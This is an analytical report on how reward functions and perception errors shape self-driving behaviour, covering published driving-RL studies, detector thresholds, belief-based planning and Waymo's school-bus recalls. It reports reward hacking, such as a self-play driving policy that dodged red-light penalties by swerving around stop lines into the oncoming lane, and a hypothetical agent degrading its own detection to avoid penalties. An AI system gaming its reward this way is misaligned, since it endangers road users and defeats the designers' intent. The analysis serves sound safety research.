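None of the reward functions in the reviewed publications strictly enforced the speed limit. They penalised a car more the further it exceeded the limit, so a car will speed whenever the time saved is worth more than the penalty. The review also found no way to relax a rule when necessary, such as letting a car cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van. Most reward functions added up their terms without ranking them by priority.

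Some of the other terms could work against safety or progress. The reward functions in two publications penalised hard braking, even though a car should brake hard when a child runs into the road. Several measured progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car could earn points while driving away from its destination. None of the systems used formal safety models such as RSS, and the reviewers found no method for validating a reward function except the eight checks, which a person has to apply by hand. They doubt that anyone could find every loophole that way.

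### Penalising a car near a red light

In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) wrote their own reward term for red lights. Their simulated car drove on a road with one lane in each direction and controlled only its speed. They first penalised it for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light or an occupied pedestrian crossing. The car stopped too early when this distance was long, and learned to break the rule without incurring the penalty when it was short.

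They do not explain how the car managed this. It chose a new speed once a second, so at 10 metres per second it covered 10 metres between decisions. If the penalty zone is only a few metres long, the car may have been in front of it at one step and beyond it at the next.

They solved this by placing an invisible vehicle at the stop line whenever the light was yellow or red or a pedestrian was crossing. The car could then use what it had learned about following other vehicles, and it never collided with anything in 25 test runs with each driving style. This works well when the car can't steer, but a car that could steer might overtake the invisible vehicle.

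The final reward seems to contain another loophole. A car that stops correctly at a red light earns 2 points per step. In the "comfort" driving mode, a car on an empty road earns at most 1.5 points per step, by driving at the speed limit. As written, the formula gives the car more points for waiting at a red light than for driving, so the car benefits from arriving just as the light turns red. The published tests don't show whether the car learned to seek out red lights.

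### Red lights in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, August 2026) reports a clearer case of reward hacking. The researchers, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, trained driving policies that they eventually want to use in a real car in Tartu. They used no examples of human driving and trained the policies through self-play, in which nearly all the moving cars in the simulation run the same policy, which learns by driving among copies of itself.

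Each training episode put 32 vehicles in a 200-metre square of a detailed map of the city, and lasted 20 to 40 seconds. The researchers gave each vehicle its own randomly chosen penalties, so that the traffic would include both careful and reckless drivers. For testing, they set every penalty to its maximum. The main terms were then:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the next waypoint on the route | +0.25 |
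| Hitting a vehicle or the road edge at $v$ metres per second | −(1 + 0.1$v$) |
| Touching a stop line while its light is red | −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering at more than 3 m/s² | −0.01 per step |
| Crossing the line at a stop or give-way sign | 0 |

The size of the red-light penalty was reasonable. Waypoints were about 5 seconds apart, and a light stayed red for at most 10 seconds, so waiting cost a car about two waypoints, or 0.5 points. Crossing the line cost 1. (During training, many cars had a penalty below 0.5 and would have gained by running a long red light, but the researchers wanted that variety.)

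The policies nevertheless ran many red lights in CARLA tests. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of these violations and estimate that about 16% were reward hacking. Each stop line in the training simulator crossed only the lane entering the junction, so the car learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the end of the line in the oncoming lane, which is more dangerous than running the red light in its own lane.

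The other 84% arose because training and CARLA defined the offence differently. Training penalised a car if any part of it was on the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has passed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. These cars had crossed the line before the light turned red, so training did not penalise them. Most of them had probably not committed an offence under a law that forbids crossing the line on red.

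### Stop signs, junctions and crossings

The Tartu map stores stop signs and give-way signs as the same kind of line. Give-way signs are much more common in the city, so Sisask and colleagues treated every such line as a give-way line and set no penalty for crossing it. A car that never stops at an empty junction therefore behaves as they intended in Tartu, but CARLA records a violation at every stop sign.

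The Tartu team watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24%, it stopped to let another vehicle pass, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Most of the violations therefore resemble Tesla's rolling stops, except that Tesla chose to permit them, while the Tartu team's resulted from its map.

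The researchers tested whether the policy used the lines by setting up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a line in front of it. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters, even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid collisions by some other convention. This works among copies of the policy because they all share the convention, but a human driver on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait.

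The researchers also left the class of each object out of the policy's input, because the perception system of the real car in Tartu does not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. The policy could still infer the class from size and speed. In 64 tests with a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, the car stopped 39% of the time. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped in 14% of tests, drove behind them in 71%, and drove in front of them in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and driving behind the pedestrian as yielding, for a total of 85%. This is generous, because a car that passes behind the pedestrian still drives over the crossing while someone is on it.

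Some lawful behaviour emerged without its own reward term. In 127 of 128 tests where a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, it changed to the correct lane before turning. This is probably because the reward penalises collisions, and turning from the wrong lane often means cutting across another car.

### Why did Gigaflow run so few red lights?

The Tartu team modelled its training on the Gigaflow simulator. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used Gigaflow to train a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow represented traffic lights and penalised red-light violations in much the same way as the Tartu team's training. The table gives the violation rates of both policies on three sets of CARLA routes.

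| Routes | Red lights, Tartu | Red lights, Gigaflow | Stop signs, Tartu | Stop signs, Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| LAV | 3.66 | 0.00 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

The Tartu team can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is scale, since Gigaflow's policy is about ten times larger and trained on about 10,000 simulated years of driving (ten days at 42 years per hour), compared with 57 years for the Tartu policy in the table. But more training should make a policy better at finding loopholes. If Gigaflow's stop lines had the same gap, and driving around them increased the reward, its policy was much more likely to discover this.

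It seems more likely that some detail differed. Gigaflow trained on CARLA's own maps, where its stop lines may have covered more of the road or matched CARLA's definition more closely. Sisask and colleagues note that the Gigaflow paper contradicts itself about whether there was a stop-sign penalty. A near-zero violation rate would be surprising without one, given what happened in Tartu. Two rewards that look the same in a published description can evidently produce very different behaviour, which is a good reason for the eighth check.

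Gigaflow is also a reason not to read too much into the crash-risk calculation. In a long self-play test, its policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which it crashed or left the road. In the Tartu version, the penalty for a collision at 14 metres per second is 2.4 points, which is about the reward for ten waypoints and far less than the reward for 5 million. A policy can become very safe under a small penalty if it rarely has anything to gain from taking risks. However, the policy achieved that record while driving among copies of itself, not among people.

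### Which faults would a better term cure?

The gap in the stop line is the easiest to fix. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. Taken literally, this would also penalise a car that entered on green and is still clearing the junction. It would be better to penalise the moment of entry, with a boundary that covers every lane:

$$\text{enters junction at }t\;\wedge\;\text{light for its approach is red at }t$$

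Harsher punishment would not have the same effect. *Pictura* (2026), another simulator based on Gigaflow's design, also defines the offence as crossing a stop line on red, and immobilises the offender for the rest of the episode. If the stop line covers only one lane, the harsher punishment gives a car more reason to drive around the line. Raising a penalty can also stop having any effect. Tartu cars often hit the road edge when the penalty for it was very low, but raising the penalty above a quarter of the maximum made no further difference.

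Before the reward term for stop signs can be improved, the map needs to distinguish them from give-way signs. A program could then check whether a car stood still before the line, which would catch the cars that rolled through empty junctions and those that stopped in the wrong place. But the dangerous 14% were failures to give way, and Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general way to determine whether a car has yielded. One candidate, from the formal junction rules of Maierhofer's group, is to test whether the other vehicle had to brake. This could be misleading in self-play, because the car on the main road often gave way when it didn't need to.

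For crossings, the Tartu team suggests penalising a car that passes a waiting pedestrian. The simulator can compute this penalty easily because its data identify which objects are pedestrians. The policy's input would still show only a small stationary object beside the road, which might equally be a bollard, and the policy can't learn to treat the two differently if they look identical. The team also assumed that the car detects every object perfectly, and says future training must include hidden objects and detection errors.

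Adding terms to the reward probably won't stop a policy from relying on other drivers to behave as it does. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested this with policies trained by self-play for 100 billion steps, some with a simple reward and others with a more complex one. Both groups did worse among cars controlled by a standard car-following formula than among copies of themselves, and the difference was larger with the complex reward. Randomising the penalties, as Gigaflow did, produces more varied traffic and more robust policies, but designers then have to choose a range for each penalty instead of a single value.

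How designers combine the terms can also help. *DriveZero* gives a car six scores between 0 and 1 at each step, for safety, compliance and comfort, and multiplies them instead of adding them. If five scores are 1 and the sixth is 0, an average would still give the car 83% of the possible reward, while the product is 0, so the car can't make up for an offence by driving smoothly. However, once one score is 0, changes in the other five have no effect on the product.

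## What happens to a reward or a rule when perception is wrong?

The Tartu reward had faulty terms, but the simulator that evaluated them always had the position of every pedestrian. A reward can also get its information from human-labelled recordings or the car's own sensors. The source matters a lot when the car fails to detect somebody.

### Where the reward gets its facts

Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes crosses an unlit street, the car's detector misses them, and the policy chooses a path that goes straight through them.

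| Source of the facts | Does the reward include the pedestrian? | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's true state | Yes | Driving fast in the dark is expensive |
| Labelled recordings | Only if an annotator marked them | The same if marked, otherwise that the path was safe |
| The car's own perception | No | That the path was safe |

In a simulator, the policy receives the full penalty for hitting a pedestrian even if nothing in its input showed one. It can learn from this to slow down on dark streets, though not to steer around someone it never detects. This works only if the simulated detector fails about as often in the dark as the real one, which is why Sisask and colleagues want to add detection errors to their training.

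*PixelPilot* (2026) is a driving model that draws boxes around road users before it outputs a path. One part of its reward measures how well these boxes overlap the annotators' boxes, and another is the Predictive Driver Model Score from the NAVSIM benchmark. Both depend on the annotations, so if the annotators missed a pedestrian in a dark image, both are calculated as if the pedestrian were not there. The paper describes the overlap term as the mean overlap of matched pairs. Unless the code counts an unmatched person as zero, a model that locates one of two people precisely scores higher on this term than one that locates both less precisely.

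A benchmark with correct labels can catch errors that the car's own software misses. *FlowR2A* (2026) tests a planner on NAVSIM recordings, and one of the failures it reports is a collision with a vehicle that came into view partway through the planned path. The planner's perception network missed the vehicle, but the benchmark still counted the collision.

Labels are expensive, so some researchers compute the reward from camera images instead. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) uses a network that measures how closely an image matches written descriptions of good and bad situations. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a model with 1 billion parameters to grade driving paths, and reports that policies trained with its grades did about as well as those trained with rule-based rewards. Such a grader can learn from far more data. But if the grader and the driving policy process the same dark image with similar networks,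 both may miss the same person, and an average benchmark score would barely reflect the error.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give a general description of this problem. They distinguish the true reward $\dot R(s)$ in a state $s$ from the reward $\hat R(s)$ that the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

The corruption function $C_s$ can differ from state to state. It might leave the reward unchanged on a bright street but reduce the penalty for a near miss to zero on a dark one. Such state-dependent corruption is harder to handle than random noise, which averages out over many drives.

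Everitt and colleagues prove that if the reward signal could be corrupted in any way, no agent can be sure of doing well. For every possible world, there is another in which the true rewards are reversed but the corruption makes the agent observe the same rewards. A thousand penalty-free drives on dark streets could mean that the car drove carefully, or that it nearly hit several people it never detected. Engineers know much more about their sensors than this theorem assumes. They also show that an agent can sometimes overcome systematic sensor errors completely if it gets information about the reward from other sources. In driving, that could be a second kind of sensor or a person who reviews the recordings.

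### A penalty that shrinks in the dark

Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian, but the software charges it only for people it has detected. With a miss rate of $m$, the average penalty is

$$W_{\text{eff}}=1{,}000\,(1-m)$$

As an illustration, suppose a driving agent loses 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian, but only if its detector registers the person. If the detector misses 5% of people by day and 30% at night, the average penalty per collision is 950 points by day and 700 at night. If driving faster earns one extra point per trip, it raises the agent's expected score by day as long as it causes fewer than one additional collision per 950 trips. At night the limit is one per 700 trips, so driving faster can cause 36% more additional collisions before it lowers the expected score, at the time when people are hardest to detect.

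This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the car is equally likely to hit people it detects and people it fails to detect. Suppose it hits one in 1,000 of the people it detects and one in 10 of those it doesn't. At night, 98% of its collisions are then with people it failed to detect, and the average penalty per collision is only 23, compared with 160 by day.

An accelerometer can register an impact even when the camera misses the pedestrian, so a real car's collision term doesn't have to shrink this much. The problem is worse for terms such as clearance or giving way, because a car that passes too close to a pedestrian it never detected has no other record of having done so.

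If the developers know the miss rate, they can correct for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) estimates how often each true reward appears as each observed one, and computes substitute rewards that are right on average. When misses are the only error, this means dividing the penalty by the share of people detected, so the software would apply a penalty of 1,429 for each collision it registers at night. The method allows a separate estimate for each state, such as day and night. It can't correct for people whom the detector misses every time, because the software never registers a penalty for hitting them that could be scaled up.

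### Rules that a miss satisfies

A rule for a pedestrian crossing might say

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{pedestrian crossing}\Rightarrow\text{car stops}\big)$$

If a car must stop for pedestrians on crossings and its detector misses one, the car's data contain no pedestrian to stop for, so driving on counts as complying with the rule. Suppose a car meets 100 people on crossings, detects 70 and stops for all of them, but drives past the other 30. Compliance calculated from the car's own log is 100%, while the true figure is 70%. A worse detector would not lower the figure from the log.

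*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) avoids this by defining the rules on the true state while the car acts on its classifier's output. In the paper's example, a car drives along a row of 65 cells towards a spot on the pavement that may hold a pedestrian, another object, or nothing. The car must stop just before that spot if a pedestrian is there, must not stop there otherwise, and must never stop earlier.

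They describe the classifier with a confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label to each kind of object. In one version it labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times in 15, as another object twice, and as nothing three times. The car can change its speed by only one unit per step. If it starts at speed 10, it has just enough room to stop, so it has to slow down at every step. The labels "pedestrian" and "object" both make it slow down, but only "pedestrian" makes it stop completely. The chance that it obeys the rule is therefore

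$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9\times\tfrac{10}{15}\approx 0.09$$

The paper prints the result as 0.895, which is ten times too high. A car limited to a speed of 1 can stop in one step, so only the last label matters. By the same reasoning, its chance of keeping the rule is about 67%. Slower driving makes the rule much easier to keep with the same classifier.

Changing the threshold cannot satisfy all the rules either. Tuning the classifier to find more pedestrians makes the car stop more reliably for people, but also more often when nobody is there, which breaks another rule. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising recall or precision alone won't meet every requirement. Their calculation assumes that each label is independent of the last and that nothing on the pavement moves, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who stays hidden for a second.

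A premise can also be false because of how somebody defined it. *Risk Management Core* (2023) examines a rule under which a pedestrian near a crosswalk intends to use it, and the car must stop. A person who crosses the road between the car and the crosswalk is not "near the crosswalk", so the rule requires no stop, even if the car detects them perfectly. Under the same rule, a crosswalk must have both a marking and a sign, so a car that missed either one would have no duty to stop.

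One partial remedy is to reverse the default, so that the car may proceed only if it has observed that the crossing is clear. If a van hides half the crossing, the car slows down because the software has not observed that half. But the rule doesn't help if the detector has a full view of the crossing and wrongly reports it as empty, a weakness that Tesla's rolling stop also had.

### When to brake for somebody who may not be there

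A detector's output is rarely certain, so the car needs a rule for acting on a possibility. Let $p$ be the probability that a person is in the way, $H$ the harm of hitting them, and $B$ the cost of braking, which includes delay, discomfort and the risk that the vehicle behind runs into the car. If braking prevents the collision, the car should brake when

$$pH>B,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{B}{H}$$

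If hitting a person carries a penalty of 1,000 points and braking a penalty of 5, the car should brake whenever the chance that an object is a person exceeds 0.5%. If many objects each have a 1% chance of being a person, the car brakes needlessly 99 times for every time it brakes for a person. Those 100 stops add 500 points in penalties but prevent a harm of 1,000, so the needless braking is correct under this objective. A driver who complains may weigh braking differently, or the detector may be giving shadows too high a probability of being people.

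A gentler response is worth taking at lower probabilities. Suppose easing off the accelerator carries a penalty of 1 and halves the expected harm. The car should then carry on below 0.2%, ease off between 0.2% and 0.8%, and brake above that. The planner in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) similarly weights the penalties for two manoeuvres by the probability that an object exists and by the detector's error rates, so the car slows smoothly for a doubtful object that is still far away. The car must meet a set of safety conditions whatever the probability.

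The threshold can also be part of a formal rule. *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) tests a crosswalk rule with a limit on acceptable risk, where hitting a pedestrian counts as 8. With limits of 0.1, 1 and 5, the simulated car stops, but closer to the crosswalk as the limit rises. With a limit of 10 it hits the pedestrian, presumably because even a collision that is certain to happen counts as only 8. In more complex scenes, such as turning across oncoming traffic, tuning the limit did not produce reasonable behaviour.

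The confidence threshold of a detector involves the same trade-off. Taylor and colleagues let $\lambda$ be the number of false alarms a designer would accept to avoid one missed object. Keeping a box that has probability $p$ of being real costs $1-p$ false alarms on average, and dropping it costs $\lambda p$. The detector should therefore keep the box when

$$p\geq\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

By default, the detector they used discards every box that scores below 0.25. If its scores were accurate probabilities, this would treat a missed object as only three times as bad as a false alarm. Tuning the threshold for the common F1 score lowers that ratio to about 1.8. In the braking example, hitting a person is 200 times as bad as braking, so a planner should respond to any object with more than a 0.5% chance of being a person, but it can't if the detector has already discarded everything below 25%.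 An engineer who picks a threshold to do well on a benchmark is in effect choosing how much a pedestrian's safety matters, perhaps without knowing it.

### Is a missed pedestrian a failure of ability?

A serious objection is that perception errors are not a specification problem. "Do not hit people" is a good objective, and a car that fails to detect someone is just bad at achieving it. A car with the right penalty for hitting people, and an accurate estimate of the chance that it has missed someone, would slow down in the dark without a separate rule requiring it.

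A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that can't observe the true state directly. *PORCA* (2018) uses a POMDP to control a car's speed among pedestrians and defines the reward on the true state. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it with every observation. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected return under that belief.

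Suppose there is somebody on a crossing on 2% of approaches, and the detector reports nobody. Ignoring false alarms, the probability that someone is there anyway is

$$\frac{0.02\,m}{0.02\,m+0.98}$$

If the detector misses 5% of pedestrians by day, the probability that one is present when it reports none is 0.10%. If it misses 30% at night, the probability is 0.61%. The car in the braking example should therefore carry on by day and slow down at night, even though the reward and the detector's report are the same, and it needs no separate rule about darkness.

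A car that plans with a POMDP can also act to gather information. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) notes that such a planner considers how its actions will affect later uncertainty, while a purely reactive one may not anticipate a danger early enough. For example, a car might slow down before a parked van to give itself time to see what is behind it. In *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026) plan paths that branch at the point where new observations are expected to show whether a pedestrian will cross. It would be needlessly slow to assume that every pedestrian will cross and unsafe to assume that none will. Their planner keeps every branch safe and uses the probabilities of crossing to choose an efficient path up to the branching point.

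*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with a trained policy. The agents drove 150 metres along a straight road in the CARLA simulator, behind vehicles that kept braking, and controlled only the throttle and brakes. Each agent received a coarse overhead map of the traffic. To imitate missed detections, the researchers deleted vehicles from the map, but the simulator still penalised the agent for hitting them.

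| Training map | Information about deletions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | Finished 85% of runs with a complete map, but always hit the vehicle in front when it was missing from the map |
| With deletions | None | Finished about 70% of runs with a complete map. When the vehicle in front was missing, it either hit it or waited until time ran out |
| With deletions | Exact | Slowed down or closed up depending on what was missing, and finished 33% of runs in which the deletions kept changing |

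The first two agents had the same reward, so the difference between reckless and defensive driving came from what they experienced in training. This is good evidence for the objection. The third agent, which was told exactly what kind of error was occurring, braked less than the second and adapted to each situation. But no real detector could provide that information, and even with it the agent failed two thirds of the time.

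The reward may explain part of that. The agent lost 50 points for a collision and the same for running out of time. By the printed formula, each metre of progress earned between 3 and 5 points, so a collision cancelled out about 10 to 17 metres of driving, and the agent also lost whatever it would have earned later. A higher collision penalty might have produced a safer agent, so even this experiment doesn't completely separate problems of ability from problems of specification.

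A planner can also become less sensitive to errors without representing a belief. *REINS* (2026) leaves extra margin in its thresholds and simulates several steps ahead before it accepts an action. When the researchers randomly dropped 5% of frames on a simulated highway, its collision rate rose from 5.7% to 6.9%, while the best competing planner's rose from 12.8% to 16.5%. This is a mild test, because the missing vehicles usually reappear in the next frame. The researchers did not test occlusion or tracking errors.

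### When the car's estimate is wrong

The objection depends on an accurate estimate of uncertainty, which is hard to get in the conditions where it matters most. If the car in the crossing example estimates its miss rate at night at 5% when it is really 30%, it calculates a risk of 0.10% and doesn't slow down when it should, even though its reward and reasoning are both correct.

Detectors often become badly calibrated in new conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors moved from one setting to another, explains that the errors can go in either direction and differ by class and size. Correcting them normally requires labelled images from the new setting, which a car driving into unfamiliar weather doesn't have. In Mahin and colleagues' tests, DETR's calibration error was above 53 percentage points in every kind of bad weather. Taylor and colleagues' model gave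 probabilities that were too low in fog, where 17% of the boxes it rated at about 9% were real objects. A car that used these estimates would be less cautious in fog than it should be.

Even a well-calibrated detector gives probabilities only for the boxes it produces. Taylor and colleagues found that their detector produced no matching box for 11% to 18% of objects, even when they kept every box that scored above 0.001. The crossing calculation avoids this problem by using a general miss rate instead of a score for each box. But someone must first have measured the miss rate for the street, weather and clothing in question.

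A belief also covers only the possibilities its designers included. Phiquepal and Toussaint optimise every contingency in their model, and say their method suits problems with a moderate number of explicit hypotheses. If each of ten pedestrians may or may not cross, there are 1,024 combinations. Other POMDP planners handle more by sampling, and according to the survey, planners for driving often stay fast enough by looking only a short way ahead or considering few actions. None of these methods can assign a probability to something missing from the model, such as the person under the Cruise car. Representing uncertainty accurately could not have led that car to the right action, because "under the car" was not one of its four options.

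If the designer defines "pedestrian" as whatever the detector labels as a pedestrian, missing a person is not an error under the objective, which covers only detected pedestrians. An agent could estimate its uncertainty accurately and still have no reason to slow down. It could even gain by making detection worse. If the penalty applies to each frame in which a detected person is within 1.5 metres, a policy may learn to pass people on the side where the cameras cover them least. This is hypothetical for cars. Everitt and colleagues describe the same incentive using the example of a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

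One way to classify a failure is by what would fix it. If reflective strips make a detector miss a person in every frame, no change to the penalty will make it find that person, so the failure is one of ability. If the software discards a box with a 10% chance of being a person, lowering the threshold would fix the problem without changing the detector, so the specification is at fault. Some failures are both. A car that drives too fast on a dark street may have a detector that misses people and a reward that never penalised the speed.

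### Thresholds with a guarantee

Some methods let the rules account for uncertainty in perception. Manas and colleagues describe prediction sets, in which the software reports all the labels an object might have, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", and the set contains the right label with a chosen probability. A planner could then apply the rule for pedestrians whenever "pedestrian" is in the set. Another method in their survey uses the rest of the scene to infer what a detector may have missed. On recorded drives, its first guess at the kind of object missing was right 87% of the time. Prediction sets don't help with people the detector missed entirely, and a guess at what kind of object is missing doesn't necessarily give the planner its location.

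Taylor and colleagues' study of thresholds for different weather conditions does count objects that the detector misses. As a baseline they used conformal risk control, a statistical method that chooses a threshold from labelled images. For each kind of weather, they took $n$ images and calculated $\hat R(\tau)$, the average share of objects missed at threshold $\tau$. They then chose the highest threshold for which

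$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\leq\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable average miss rate, in this case 20%. The extra $1/(n+1)$ allows for the limited number of images. With 100 images, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of objects in the sample, and with only four images, it may miss none.

The method guarantees that, on average, the detector will miss no more than 20% of the objects in a new image from the same kind of weather. This holds only if the new image is exchangeable with the images used to set the threshold, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. That assumption fails in a new city or when the lens is dirty.

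On DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic images in bad weather, using a separate threshold for each condition kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in fog, rain, snow and sand, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. On night images from BDD100K, separate thresholds brought the miss rate back to no more than 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Tracking software would remove many of these, since false alarms tend to flicker, but it might also remove some of the faint detections the lower threshold was meant to recover.

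The guarantee is much weaker than it may sound. Like a benchmark average, it counts a distant parked car as much as a child in front of the bumper, and it would still hold if the detector missed the same pedestrian in every frame. It also requires the car to know what kind of weather it is in, and the researchers' own camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog. Dividing the data into finer groups, such as children at night in rain, would make the guarantee more relevant, but *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar detectors, notes that the guarantee becomes uninformative when a group contains few examples.

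Taylor and colleagues therefore propose letting the designer set the weight $\lambda$ directly. Their software estimates the probability $p$ that each box is real and keeps the box when $p\geq 1/(1+\lambda)$. They trained the estimate on 21,831 images, and its calibration error on other images from the same collection was 0.11 percentage points. The software also estimates the number of false alarms as it runs, without labels.

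With fixed penalties for misses and false alarms, using a separate threshold for each kind of weather made almost no difference. The total penalty was between 0.98 and 1.03 times the total with a single threshold. This is consistent with the earlier results, because a fixed miss rate requires the detector to keep finding people at night however many false alarms that causes, while fixed penalties let it miss more of them when finding them would cause too many false alarms. A designer has to decide which of these counts as safe. A better detector would reduce the difference between them, but the designer would still have to choose.

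A fixed $\lambda$ does not yet guarantee a limit on the miss rate. The researchers plan to add that guarantee by raising $\lambda$ in any weather where the designer's chosen value would lead to too many missed objects. Even then, no value of $\lambda$ can bring the miss rate below 11% to 18%, the share of objects that the detector never finds. Reducing the danger from those objects requires a better detector, another sensor or a lower speed.

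## What do the school-bus and construction-zone failures of robotaxis show?

A US company that recalls driving software has to tell NHTSA what the software did wrong and how the new version differs. Waymo doesn't publish its reward terms or weights, so its recall filings from 2025 and 2026 are some of the best public evidence of what its driving software prioritises. The fixes they describe also help readers judge whether the software lacked an ability or had a badly specified objective.

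### A bus that seemed to be blocked

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. On an undivided road, drivers in both directions generally have to stop and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back. The rule protects children who may be hidden by the bus.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off on the right. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

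The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its school buses by early December. In one, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication, a car passed the bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo would do so, but the company refused.

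Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it says that stopping for school buses conflicted with another aim of the design, which was to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

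In the notation of the formal traffic rules, the two aims could look like this:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{school bus ahead with stop arm out}\Rightarrow\text{stay stopped}\big)$$

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{blocking a priority vehicle}\Rightarrow\text{move out of the way}\big)$$

Both aims are sensible, and they rarely conflict, because a bus with its arm out isn't about to move. But if the software wrongly predicts that the bus will move, both aims apply at once and the car follows whichever it ranks higher, which for Waymo's cars was the wrong one.

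That ranking had apparently done no harm for some time. According to the filing, the cars already had the features for priority vehicles, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Most of the fleet had this release by mid-September. Engineers trying to improve prediction had therefore changed how the cars obeyed a traffic law without editing either rule.

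Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, and the company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo could also have narrowed the second premise so that a vehicle counts as blocked only if it is free to move, but the car would still have had to predict correctly what the bus was about to do.

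The filing lists 12 police citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. According to the filing, the cars' sensors and ability to avoid people worked fully as the cars passed the buses. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't help a child hidden by the bus until the last moment.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

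The best-documented incident, on 12 January 2026, seems to have had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based on video, describes a bus picking up students in Austin just before 8 a.m., in daylight and clear weather. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane.

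The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth human driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. Nobody was hurt.

The software's first decision was right. A human agent then gave it the wrong answer about a condition its next decision depended on, much as a faulty detector might have. The NTSB has not yet established why the agent made the mistake or how much of the scene the agent could see.

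The software also had to decide how far to trust the answer. Suppose that, before asking, it put the chance of active signals at 80%. Suppose too that agents wrongly answer "No" for 2% of buses with active signals, and correctly answer "No" for 98% of the rest. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.02}{0.8\times 0.02+0.2\times 0.98}\approx 7.5\%$$

These numbers are invented, but a 7.5% chance of driving past a loading school bus is far too high when the car could wait half a minute instead. A designer could require a second agent to confirm the answer, or have the car stay put while its own cameras detect a stop arm. Waymo hasn't published the rule its cars follow when a remote answer contradicts their sensors.

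### Most incidents came after the fix

Two days later, a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route in Austin. On 25 March 2026, another passed an Austin bus while children were boarding. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB added this incident to its investigation.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall has worked. NHTSA says it did so because most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation took place after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo had updated every affected car. The query will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents. Opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and this one was still open in early December.

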